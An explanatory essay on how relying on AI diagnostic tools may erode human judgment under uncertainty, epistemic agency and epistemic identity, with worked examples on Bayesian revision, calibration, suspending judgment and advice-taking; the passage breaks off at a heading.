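# How reliance on AI may erode judgment under uncertainty, epistemic agency and epistemic identity

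## How answers can stay good while judgment weakens

People who rely on an AI system for answers may lose some of their ability to weigh evidence and decide what to believe, even while their answers stay as good as before or improve. This loss is usually called "deskilling", and worry about machines causing it goes back to the factories of the late nineteenth century, as *The AI Deskilling Paradox* recounts in Communications of the ACM. AI systems now draft contracts, write code and diagnose disease, so the worry extends to lawyers, programmers, doctors and the students who hope to join them. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that research on AI safety rarely deals with deskilling, if at all.

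Suppose a hospital doctor has practised for fifteen years and, for the last three, has used an AI system that reads a patient's notes and test results and ranks the likely diagnoses. Since she began using it, her diagnoses have been right at least as often as before, and probably more often, but her own judgment may still have declined.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked a summit in New York what would happen to doctors at the bedside once AI could diagnose difficult cases more accurately and at lower cost. Accuracy figures for doctors who use AI can't settle this question, because they measure the doctor and the system together.

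Some invented numbers make the problem plain. Suppose that she used to get 80 cases in every 100 right on her own. The first version of the AI gets 90 right. She spots five of its ten mistakes and never overrules it when it is right, so together they reach 95. Three years on, a newer version gets 95 right by itself. She now spots none of its mistakes, and working alone she would manage only 70. Together they still reach 95. The hospital's chart shows a jump from 80 to 95 and then a flat line, while her own contribution has gone from five cases to nothing. (Part of that drop could be innocent, since the mistakes that a better system still makes may be harder to spot. The fall from 80 to 70 is the worrying figure, and it is the one that nobody at the hospital has.)

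Her judgment has declined, then, only if, with no AI suggestion or a wrong one, she would now do worse with a patient than she would have done three years ago. The difference would also have to be more than the effect of a week when she was tired.

### Performance, capacity, exercise and willingness

Performance is the quality of the output, whoever or whatever produced it. Capacity is what a person could do across a range of conditions, including without the AI or when it is wrong. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, propose measuring the two separately. To assess an individual, they would look at unassisted work, what the person retains and can apply to new problems, and whether she spots errors unprompted. To assess the person and the AI together, they would look at joint output, its reliability and the quality of the oversight. An organisation is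 a further case, since a hospital can keep a skill in its routines and its other staff after one doctor has lost it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the possibility that the "coupled" human-AI system becomes more capable while the "decoupled" human becomes less so.

Riva and colleagues separate the person from the system because the separation suits their question, and they make no claim about where a mind ends. One could object to the separation, because some philosophers count a notebook or a computer as part of the mind that uses it. On that view, which Riva and colleagues don't deny, the doctor and her software might form one thinker, who has improved. Their approach still seems right, because whoever the thinker is, it is useful to know what the doctor can do without the software.

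Having a capacity also differs from exercising it on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She can't serve at that moment, but in a good sense she still has the ability to. Similarly, a doctor who accepts the AI's first suggestion on a busy afternoon has left her skill unused, but she hasn't necessarily lost it.

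The same entry describes abilities that a person can exercise only in a narrow range of conditions, like that of a player who can serve only on a good court with hardly any wind. The doctor, similarly, might choose well among five diagnoses that the AI has listed yet be unable to draw up the list herself. She would still have an ability, but a narrower one than before. *Deskilling dilemma* warns of roughly this kind of clinician, who excels in well-supported situations and struggles with ambiguous or new ones. So we can't say whether she can still diagnose without specifying the conditions.

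A right answer also shows little about capacity. Anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one in a thin sense, which the philosopher Alfred Mele contrasts with abilities that involve some control over the result. A doctor who agrees with a correct AI suggestion may have checked it against what she knows, or may have accepted it without checking. Greengrass (2026) notes in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that two encounters with an AI can end in the same clinical decision even though the clinician thought much more in one than in the other.

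The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* explains that voluntary thinking takes both ability and inclination, so someone who is able to think a problem through may still not do it. In its example, a woman develops a sudden rash. Her pharmacist had once warned her that her medication might cause an allergic reaction. If she lacked confidence in her ability to work things out, she might just assume that the pharmacist's explanation was right, even though she was able to compare it with others. A doctor could come to accept an AI's answers in the same way. Poon told the summit that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". The clinicians may have become worse at working alone, or they may have stopped trusting themselves to do it.

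The table puts the doctor in four situations, each of which alters her performance and at most one of the other three.

| Situation | Performance with the AI | Capacity | Exercise | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She writes down her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's, and her own is wrong more often than it used to be | Up | Down | Same | Same |
| Short appointments leave her time only to approve the suggestion | Up | Same | Down | Same |
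| A hospital rule makes her write her own diagnosis first; she does it well, and would stop tomorrow if the rule lapsed | Up | Same | Same | Down |
| A faulty update makes the AI worse, and she can't catch every extra mistake | Down | Same | Same | Same |

An administrator who saw just the first column would worry only about the doctor in the last row, whose judgment is fine.

Each case describes a single moment, but over time the columns affect one another. Many philosophers hold that a person needs practice to keep a skill as well as to acquire it. If so, the doctor with short appointments may keep her capacity for some months and then begin to lose it, and the same will happen to the doctor who has lost interest once the rule lapses. "Erosion" here means a lasting decline in the capacity itself. Disuse and disinclination may cause erosion, but neither proves that it has occurred.

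### Judgment, agency and identity

More precisely, the doctor might lose her judgment under uncertainty, which is the ability to form, hold back or revise a belief when the evidence does not settle the question. This includes knowing how sure to be and when to give no answer yet. More than a century ago, the philosopher John Dewey gave the example of a physician who sees the conspicuous signs of typhoid in a patient but avoids a conclusion until he has questioned the patient further and run tests.

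Epistemic agency is a person's capacity to govern their beliefs in light of reasons. Accounts differ on what this requires. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) treats it as control over how one forms and revises beliefs, and argues that AI can make this control harder to exercise without removing the capacity for it. His example is Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science doesn't support their beliefs. She remains free to change her mind, but what she sees online keeps drawing her back to those beliefs.

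Epistemic identity is the part of a person's identity that concerns knowing. In *Talking and Thinking with AI*, Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025) say it consists of a person's basic beliefs about knowledge, her habits and abilities in forming beliefs, and what she values in knowledge, such as truth or understanding. They add that the identity a person thinks she has can differ from her actual one. The doctor may think of herself as someone who works out every case, even though for a year she has mostly been approving what the screen shows.

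A person could lose one of these and keep the others, or most of them:

- The doctor's judgment may go first. She still asks for reasons, still changes her mind when she finds good ones, and still cares about understanding her patients' illnesses. But she has lost her feel for how strongly a given symptom points to a given disease, and she is now too sure of her first idea.
- Her agency may go while her judgment stays sharp. On written cases she weighs the evidence as well as ever. On the ward, her belief about the patient follows the AI's suggestion even after she has noticed a good reason against it.
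- Her identity may change while the other two hold. She diagnoses well and makes up her own mind, yet she has come to see diagnosis as the machine's business and herself as the person who explains the result to the family. She used to want to understand a case, and now a correct label satisfies her.

Judgment and epistemic identity aren't entirely separate, because Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik count a person's epistemic abilities and habits as part of her identity. A large enough loss of judgment would therefore also change her identity. Her beliefs about knowledge and how much she values it can still change without any loss of judgment, and such a change need not be a loss. For example, some doctors might be right to care less about making diagnoses themselves.

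### Losing a skill and never forming one

The doctor in the example developed her skill before she used AI, but a student who enters medical school this year may never develop it. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), Rachael Bedard, a practising physician, writes that AI improves her own work but worries about what it means for her students and residents.

Medical writers have settled on three terms, which Greengrass credits to the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol. Deskilling is the erosion of a skill someone already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning a distorted skill from wrong or biased AI output. So far these terms mostly describe risks. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that several papers warn of them but that there is little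 data.

Never-skilling is easiest to see in the differential, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. If an AI always produces the first list, trainees get no practice in making one. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on, so that learners first drive for themselves when it switches off.

This difference affects how the damage can be detected. One can compare the doctor with her earlier self, but the student has no such baseline. His unaided scores may well rise every year, only by less than they would have otherwise, and detecting that shortfall requires comparing him with students who trained differently.

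A single unaided test may not tell the two conditions apart either. Greengrass explains why using "illness scripts", doctors' mental pictures of how a disease typically presents. A doctor whose script has faded and a doctor who never formed it can both fail to recognise the disease in the same patient. But people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so Greengrass predicts that the first doctor will improve quickly after seeing a few such cases and the second will not. Nobody has yet tested this sensible prediction on doctors who use AI, though doing so would be fairly cheap.

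An experienced doctor could be deskilled in one part of her work and never-skilled in another. When she meets a rare disease for the first time, she is a beginner at diagnosing it. If the AI names the disease before she has puzzled over it, she may never form the script for it. Greengrass suspects that this happens most with unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, where doctors most want help and would also learn the most.

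Mis-skilling would show up differently. A person who has absorbed an AI's errors will repeat them when working alone, which *AI In Dental Education* lists as one form the risk can take. Counting right and wrong answers would not reveal this, so the examiner has to check whether the person's mistakes match the AI's.

### From a suspicion to a response

If a doctor does badly on a test without AI, the score means little until someone has specified the capacity in question and the conditions under which she ought to have it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a shift in physicians' core competence from memorising facts to checking and adjusting what the AI produces. A recall test could mislead here because it would record a doctor who had made that shift simply as having declined.

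Once we have specified the capacity, we need to explain how AI could have weakened it, since the doctor may be doing worse because she is exhausted or because her patients are sicker than before. One possible explanation is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an external aid to save effort. If offloading is the cause, we would expect her to get worse at the tasks she handed over but not at the ones she kept.

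Testing makes sense only after that, either by making the AI err to see whether the doctor notices or by taking it away. Both tests work far better with a measurement from before she began using the AI. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". If no one measured the doctor's skill three years ago, deskilling may be hard to detect even in hindsight.

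Even a real loss of skill may not matter. Tanner also quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the newer tools can deal with many of those complications. His example is a fair argument against assuming that every lost skill is a harm. It applies less well to the skill of catching a tool's mistakes, which stays useful as long as the tool makes them.

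The response comes last because it depends on everything before it. Extra practice would help the doctor whose own diagnoses have become worse, but it would do little for the one whose appointments are too short or the one who works cases out only because a rule requires her to.

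## Deciding what good judgment under uncertainty requires

To tell whether the doctor's judgment has declined, an examiner needs some idea of what good judgment is. The examiner can't rely on correct answers alone, because the evidence in these cases is inconclusive and a careful doctor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a woman comes into the hospital short of breath. She might have a clot in her lung, which can kill her. Doctors treat clots with blood thinners, but these can cause dangerous bleeding, and she might instead have pneumonia or a panic attack. The doctor has roughly six tasks, and an AI answer can replace part of each.

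| Step | What the doctor does | What an AI answer can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Settles whether she is asking what is causing the breathlessness, whether it is a clot, or whether the patient can go home | Much of it, if a ranked list of diagnoses is on the screen before she has settled on a question |
| Gathering evidence | Takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests | Reading the notes and proposing tests, but not noticing what nobody has recorded |
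| Estimating | Works out how likely a clot is | Nearly all of it |
| Stating confidence | Says how sure she is | A percentage, which she still has to decide whether to trust |
| Deciding whether to answer | Commits to a diagnosis or waits | In practice often all of it, since a ranked list always has something at the top |
| Revising | Changes her estimate when new evidence comes in | Recalculating whenever a new result enters the record |

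Deciding how much to trust an estimate is harder to delegate than making the estimate. If an AI puts the chance of a clot at 60%, a doctor still has to judge whether to believe that figure for her patient. She could ask a second AI, but then she would have to judge whether to believe that one too. At some point she relies on her own sense of when a source is likely to be wrong.

Framing is probably the easiest step to lose without noticing, because it takes so little time. In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, the philosopher Friedman (2024) describes a short stage in which a person tries to understand a question and searches her memory for the answer. If she finds none, she may open the question and try to find out. Friedman wasn't writing about AI, but her account suggests that a doctor who reads an AI's estimate of "clot, 60%" before searching her own memory may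 never open the question.

### Revising a belief

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a clot. A test comes back positive in 80% of patients who have a clot and 10% of those who don't. (The numbers are invented.) The woman tests positive. How likely is it now that she has a clot?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the answer. Write P(clot) for the probability of a clot before the test, and P(positive | clot) for the probability of a positive test if there is a clot. Then:

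P(clot | positive) = P(positive | clot) × P(clot) ÷ P(positive)

Positive results come from patients with and without clots, so P(positive) is (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.17. The probability that she has a clot is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47%.

The calculation is easier with counts of patients. Of 100 such patients, 10 have a clot, and 8 of those test positive. The other 90 have no clot, and 9 of those test positive. So 17 patients test positive, and 8 of them have a clot. If the woman had tested negative, she would have been one of 83 patients, of whom only 2 have a clot, and her probability of having a clot would have dropped to about 2%.

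Odds are easier to use than probabilities when evidence arrives one piece at a time. The odds of a clot start at 1 to 9. A positive result is eight times as common among patients with a clot as among patients without one, so the doctor multiplies the odds by eight and gets 8 to 9, which is again a probability of 47%.

She can go wrong in either direction. If she forgets how rare clots are and starts from even odds, she ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%. If she gives the new evidence too little weight, her estimate stays too close to her starting 10%. Psychologists have found that people make both mistakes.

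The classic evidence for the first comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They told some people that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Everyone then read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the group, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have been 5.44 times as high for the people told that engineers were the majority, but both sets of people gave essentially the same probabilities. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and people gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer whichever figures they had heard. When they had no sketch, people used the proportions correctly.

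Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged the probability that each sketch described an engineer by how closely it resembled a typical one. A doctor would make the same mistake if she diagnosed a clot because the patient's symptoms matched the textbook description, without asking how many patients with those symptoms turn out to have something else.

People make the opposite mistake when they judge samples drawn from an urn. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. If red and white were equally likely to be the majority colour before the draws, the odds that it is red are 8 to 1 given the first sample and 16 to 1 given the second. Most people feel that the first sample is stronger evidence because a higher proportion of it is red, and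 the odds they give in such problems are far less extreme than the correct ones.

The AI's suggestion is evidence too, and the doctor can treat it like a test result. Suppose the AI also flags a clot. If its flags were as accurate as the test and its mistakes were independent of the test's, she should multiply the odds by eight again, to 64 to 9, or about 88%. But the AI has read the test result. If it flagged a clot only because the test was positive, the flag adds nothing and she should stay at 47%. The right probability will usually be between the two, and to estimate it she needs to know something about what went into the AI's answer. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people become more confident when several pieces of information agree, even if they agree because they overlap, and a doctor could make this error by taking the AI's agreement as confirmation.

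### Knowing how sure to be

A doctor's confidence is well calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. One case can't show this, so an examiner has to collect many of her judgments, note how sure she was each time, and find out what each patient had.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, turns such a record into a single number. Each claim counts as 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the stated confidences, written as fractions. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

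Suppose a doctor makes ten claims, each with 70% confidence, and seven are true. She is off by 0.3 on each true claim and by 0.7 on each false one. The squares of these errors are 0.09 and 0.49, so the total is 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10, and her score is the average, 0.21. A colleague makes the same ten claims with 100% confidence. He is off by 0 on each true claim and by 1 on each false one, so his score is 0.30, which is worse. An exam that counted only right answers would give them the same mark, because both got seven right.

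The doctor who says 70% each time is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which three of her claims are false. A third colleague might say 100% for five of the ten, all of them true, and 40% for the other five, two of which are true. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his score is 0.12. He does better because his confidence helps separate the true claims from the false ones, an ability psychologists call resolution.

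Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) point out in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* that a person's confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its resolution is perfect. Someone who assigned 41% confidence to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew her habit could sort her right answers from her wrong ones without a mistake.

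A doctor also needs resolution to catch an AI's errors, but a good Brier score can hide the fact that she has lost it. The doctor described earlier uses an AI that gets 95 cases in 100 right, and she no longer spots any of its mistakes. If she says 95% every time, she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0475. Before she had the AI, she got 80 cases in 100 right, and if she said 80% every time, she scored 0.16. Her score has improved by more than two-thirds even though she no longer contributes anything of her own. An examiner should therefore score her confidence on cases she works out alone. On cases with the AI, the examiner should check whether she becomes less sure when it is wrong.

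Koriat and Goldsmith also found some evidence that the form of a question affects resolution. They gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a test of 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students had to produce each answer, and others chose from a list of five. Both groups were only slightly overconfident. Students who produced their answers averaged 50% confidence and got 47% right, while those who chose from a list averaged 67% confidence and got 64% right. But the students who produced their answers were better at telling which ones were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.87 for them and 0.68 for the students with lists.

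Part of the difference is unavoidable, because someone who picks blindly from five options is right a fifth of the time and so can never be sure of being wrong. The difference is still suggestive, because a doctor who tries to name a disease and can't has learned that she doesn't know, whereas one who reads five suggestions from an AI will usually find one that looks plausible. The questions were trivia and no AI was involved, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison until someone repeats it with diagnoses.

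### Holding back an answer

At 47%, the doctor might reasonably decline to say yet whether the patient has a clot. Philosophers call this suspending judgment, and it takes more than having no belief. A surgeon who has never heard of the patient has no belief about whether she has a clot either, but he isn't suspending judgment. In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, directed at a question.

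One of her reasons is grammatical. We can say that the doctor suspends judgment about whether the patient has a clot, but not that she suspends judgment that the patient has one. Another reason is that people can suspend judgment without being able to think of the possible answers. Anyone who understands the question "What is the earth's core made of?" can leave it open, including someone who has never heard of sulphur and so couldn't consider whether the core contains it.

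Friedman also thinks that a person who suspends judgment on a question is always, in a sense, inquiring into it. This kind of inquiry requires only some interest in the answer and some alertness to information that bears on it. She compares it to curiosity, since someone can be curious about a thing all her life and never look it up.

The philosopher Matt McGrath doubts that suspending judgment requires interest in the question. Suppose that you must decide whether someone should lose their job, and better evidence will arrive next week. You are afraid of making up your mind too early, so you make yourself incurious until then. McGrath thinks that you are still suspending judgment. Friedman replies that if you have lost all interest, you have dropped the question and are in what she calls the null state, with no belief about the question and no attitude to it. She grants that intuition alone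 won't decide the case, but she argues that keeping a question in mind takes some effort, and it is hard to see why anyone would make that effort for a question that didn't interest them.

Friedman and McGrath also disagree about when suspension begins. Friedman now holds that we suspend judgment as soon as we open a question, and that we stay suspended while we look into it. McGrath thinks we suspend judgment later, when we have looked at the evidence and found it insufficient. McGrath imagines someone who starts to think about a question and immediately faints. It seems odd to say that she suspended judgment, since she had hardly started. Friedman used the same sort of case in *Suspended Judgment* (2013), before she changed her mind.

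Whoever is right about the word, the distinction between an open question and a dropped one is useful on a ward. Two doctors leave the diagnosis box blank at the end of a shift. One checks the next blood result as soon as it arrives, and the other has stopped thinking about the patient. An examiner who counted blank boxes would credit both with caution. To tell them apart, the examiner would have to see what each did when new evidence came in. (How far a doctor can choose to keep a question open depends on how much control people have over their beliefs, which is a matter of epistemic agency.)

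Withholding an answer also differs from suspending judgment, because withholding is an act and suspending is a state of mind. The doctor may be fairly convinced that the patient has a clot but leave it out of the record because a wrong entry would do harm. A student who has suspended judgment on an exam question may still write down a guess if there is no penalty for errors.

When should someone answer? Suppose that a right answer gains her g, a wrong one loses her l, and withholding brings neither gain nor loss. If her confidence is p, then answering is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average. This is more than zero when p(g + l) is greater than l, so she should answer when:

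p > l ÷ (g + l)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a person should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure. If it does ten times as much harm, she should wait until she is about 91% sure.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested people with these stakes. Students first had to answer every question and say how sure they were, then took the same test again with the option to skip questions. Each right answer earned one shekel, and each wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten. For each student, the researchers found the confidence cut-off that best separated the answers given from those withheld. These cut-offs matched 92% of the students' decisions. They averaged 61% under the mild penalty and 84% under the heavy one, compared with the 50% and 91% the formula gives. The students therefore adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the formula requires.

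Being able to skip questions made students' answers much more reliable. Those who had to produce their own answers got 47% right when they had to answer everything. When they could skip, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the mild penalty and 88% under the heavy one. However, they answered fewer questions correctly overall, about 38% of the total.

All this depends on confidence that tracks the truth. In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith included questions that people often answer confidently but wrongly, such as the capital of Australia, which many think is Sydney. On these questions the students averaged 32% confidence and got 12% right, and their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They still used it to decide when to answer, with about the same cut-off as for ordinary questions. That policy was sound, but the confidence they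 based it on was unreliable.

In a hospital, waiting usually has a downside too. If waiting loses w, the same algebra gives a threshold of (l − w) ÷ (g + l). Suppose a right diagnosis gains 1 (g) and a wrong one loses 4 (l). If waiting loses nothing, the doctor should commit only above 80%, so at 47% she should hold back and order a scan. If the patient is getting worse and waiting loses 2, the threshold falls to 40%, so she should commit even though she is still only 47% confident in the diagnosis.

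A doctor who says "I don't know" less often than she used to may have become overconfident, or less careful about the harm her mistakes could do. But if she now has a reliable AI, she should be more confident and answer more often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. The AI in those experiments was usually wrong, so its reliability could not justify the change.

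### Taking advice

Psychologists had a way of measuring how much people rely on a source long before the source was an AI. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the chance of a clot at 40%, the AI puts it at 80%, and she settles on 52%, she has moved 12 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the AI's. The weight she gave its advice is therefore 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

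Studies usually find that people move their estimates too little towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. A common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimates but can't see those behind other people's.

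"Too little" here means less than 50%. That benchmark assumes that two people make independent errors of about the same size, in which case the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either one, and moving halfway is best. If the adviser is more accurate, the best weight is higher. Suppose that the AI's typical error is half the size of the doctor's. If their errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, she should give its estimate a weight of 80%, because the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, which gives 4 to 1. Moving halfway would be too little with this AI but too much with one that is less accurate than she is, so an examiner can't tell from the weight alone whether she is deferring more than she should.

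People can also reach the same average weight by using advice in different ways. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that people often keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's outright instead of blending the two. Compromise was the most common response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied widely, and in some, people rejected the advice more often than they compromised. So a doctor with an average weight of 0.3 might move every estimate about 30% of the way towards the AI's, or she might adopt the AI's answer without checking it in three cases out of ten and ignore it in the rest.

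The figure can also depend on how it is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants received advice from several sources, including a "personal" AI. The pooled weight on the AI's advice was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. The weight-of-advice formula gave 0.41 for the same source and 0.44 for a human expert. Those two figures exclude cases in which the advice was within five units of the person's first forecast, because dividing by a tiny distance can produce absurd ratios, and they cap the remaining values between 0 and 1. Since 0.41 falls inside the interval, the two methods may not disagree. But if an examiner used one method in the first year and the other in the third, a doctor's reliance could appear to change when it had not.

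A good judge gives advice more weight when it deserves more. A better test than how far the doctor moves towards the AI on average is whether they move further on the kinds of case where it does well than on the kinds where it does badly. This requires the doctor to apply resolution to someone else's answers.

### Choosing the standard

Most of the standards set for the doctor so far come from probability theory. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people should be judged by those standards, and the answer affects what would count as a decline in judgment.

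Tversky and Kahneman held that people judge probabilities with a few rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as judging by resemblance. They called these rules "quite useful" but showed that they lead to systematic errors. Their work started a research programme on heuristics and biases. Gigerenzer (1991) attacked the programme, though he credited it with making judgment under uncertainty a central topic in psychology.

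Gigerenzer's best-known target is the Linda problem. People read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, then say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replies that the researchers may be the ones in error. In ordinary English "probable" can mean plausible, and some people take "bank teller" here to mean one who isn't a feminist. He also sides with the statisticians who hold that the laws of probability concern repeated events and don't automatically apply to a single fact about one woman. He thinks researchers should study the content of a problem before choosing a standard for judging answers, but that they had instead picked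 a theorem and added a story afterwards.

He also had experimental results. When researchers asked about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event, the share of people who made the Linda mistake fell to 20% or less. When they stated the numbers in problems like the doctor's as counts of people ("8 of the 10 sick patients test positive") instead of percentages ("80% of the sick test positive"), about three times as many answers agreed with Bayes' rule. In one set of experiments, that was roughly half of the answers.

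Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that Gigerenzer had caricatured them. They said they had often compared people's judgments with measured facts, not only with Bayes' rule. They accepted that later studies had found people using base rates (how common each outcome is) more than in the engineer experiment, though generally still less than they should. But they denied that counting cases solves the problem. Gigerenzer had imagined a physician in a society without writing who learns from experience how often a symptom goes with a disease. Kahneman and Tversky pointed to a similar experiment by Gluck and Bower, in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the right answer after each one. Each patient had either a rare disease (25% of cases) or a common one (75%). Asked afterwards how often patients with a given symptom had the rare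 disease, people answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

That experiment seems to me a real difficulty for the view that experience alone makes people good at this. Gigerenzer has a stronger case about content. Suppose an exam gives the doctor the clot problem with a prior of 10%, and she answers 77% when the correct answer is 47%. She is badly wrong by the exam's prior, but perhaps 30% of such patients in her own clinic, which takes referrals, have clots. With that prior, the odds go from 3 to 7 up to 24 to 7, which is 77%. She has done the revision perfectly for the patients she knows. Gigerenzer (2001) argues more generally that people asked about a single case will fill in a group to compare it with, and that an examiner who doesn't find out which group they chose can't say what the right answer was.

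Gigerenzer also defends simple rules by arguing that they can work well in environments that suit them. He and Daniel Goldstein developed models in which knowing less can lead to more accurate answers. Suppose you have to say which of two foreign cities is larger and have heard of only one. If you choose that one, you will probably be right, because people tend to hear more about large cities. Someone who has heard of both can't use this rule and may do worse.

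Now compare two ways in which the doctor might have changed after three years with the AI:

- She used to suspect a clot in anyone who was breathless soon after an operation. She couldn't have put a number on it, but the rule worked well on her ward. Since then the AI has shown her hundreds of probabilities, and she has become good at textbook problems while losing the habit of asking about operations. By the standard of probability theory her judgment has improved. By Gigerenzer's it has declined, because she would now do worse with the patients she actually sees.
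- She has picked up a new rule, which is to accept the AI's first suggestion unless something about the patient looks odd. While the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, this rule suits her surroundings very well, and on Gigerenzer's standard it could count as good judgment. An examiner who asked her to revise a probability by hand might find that she no longer can, and would record a loss.

The second case shows that a standard based on fit also requires deciding which surroundings count. A rule that fits a ward with a working AI may fail on the same ward when the AI is down or a new disease arrives. Probability theory has an advantage when conditions change in this way. If the share of such patients with clots rises from 10% to 30%, a doctor who understands Bayes' rule can work out that a positive test now means a 77% chance of a clot rather than 47%, while a doctor with a rule of thumb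 has to get enough diagnoses wrong before she notices the change.

An examiner can avoid much of the dispute when comparing a doctor with her earlier self. The examiner can use cases like those she sees in practice, ask the questions in the same form both times, and score her answers against what the patients turned out to have. Kahneman and Tversky also compared people's answers with measured facts, and Gigerenzer's complaint about ignoring content would mostly not apply. Keeping the same form is important because if the first test gave her percentages and the second gave her counts of patients, which are easier to work with, her score could rise enough to hide a real loss.

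## Deciding what counts as epistemic agency

A doctor can decide to order a scan or to write "clot" in the record, but she can't just decide to believe that her patient has a clot. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that people govern their beliefs. If nobody chooses what to believe, believing seems to be something that happens to people, and it is unclear what a doctor would lose if her beliefs came to follow an AI system's answers. Philosophers disagree about the solution, and their disagreement matters in practice because a doctor who approves the AI's diagnosis without checking it exercises her epistemic agency on some accounts and not on others.

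### Why people can't believe at will

In 1988 the philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether, if someone offered them $500 million, they could start to believe that the United States is still a British colony just by deciding to. He was sure that he couldn't, and he doubted that anyone else could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) explains that people can still influence their beliefs indirectly. For example, a doctor can open a test result and will then believe what it shows. Over several months, she can also shift her opinions by changing what she reads and whom she talks to.

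Bernard Williams thought that the concept of belief rules out believing at will. To believe something is to take it to be true. If people could believe at will, they could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and they would know they had this power. But someone who knew she had acquired an attitude without regard to its truth could hardly consider it a belief. Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary people, the Credamites, who occasionally will themselves into a belief and immediately forget doing so. Since they don't remember how the belief began, they can go on taking it to be true.

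*Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) accepts that the Credamites defeat Williams's argument and offers a different one. Suppose the hospital pays the doctor a bonus whenever she sincerely agrees with the AI. The bonus gives her a reason to want to believe that the patient has a clot, but has no bearing on whether there is one. If she finds the test results convincing, she thereby believes that there is a clot, whereas if she finds the bonus convincing, she only comes to think that the belief would be good to have. She must still do something to herself to acquire the belief, as even a Credamite must, however quickly.

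Hieronymi calls this managerial control, because it resembles the control people have over cars and coffee cups. She thinks people also have evaluative control over their beliefs, which they exercise by answering the question of what is true. When the doctor concludes that the patient has a clot, the belief is her answer to a question, even though she didn't choose it the way she might choose a coat.

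Some philosophers think that people can directly choose what to believe when the evidence is finely balanced. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking towards a road sign. From far away she should have no opinion about what it says, and from two feet away she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Somewhere in between, Roeber argues, either attitude is reasonable and she can choose between them. If he is right, a doctor with fairly good evidence of a clot may sometimes be free either to believe that there is one or to withhold judgment. Introspection doesn't settle the matter. Descartes thought that experience showed people can withhold assent from anything uncertain, while the fourteenth-century friar Robert Holcot thought it showed that nobody can choose a side of an open question.

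### Whether believing is something people do

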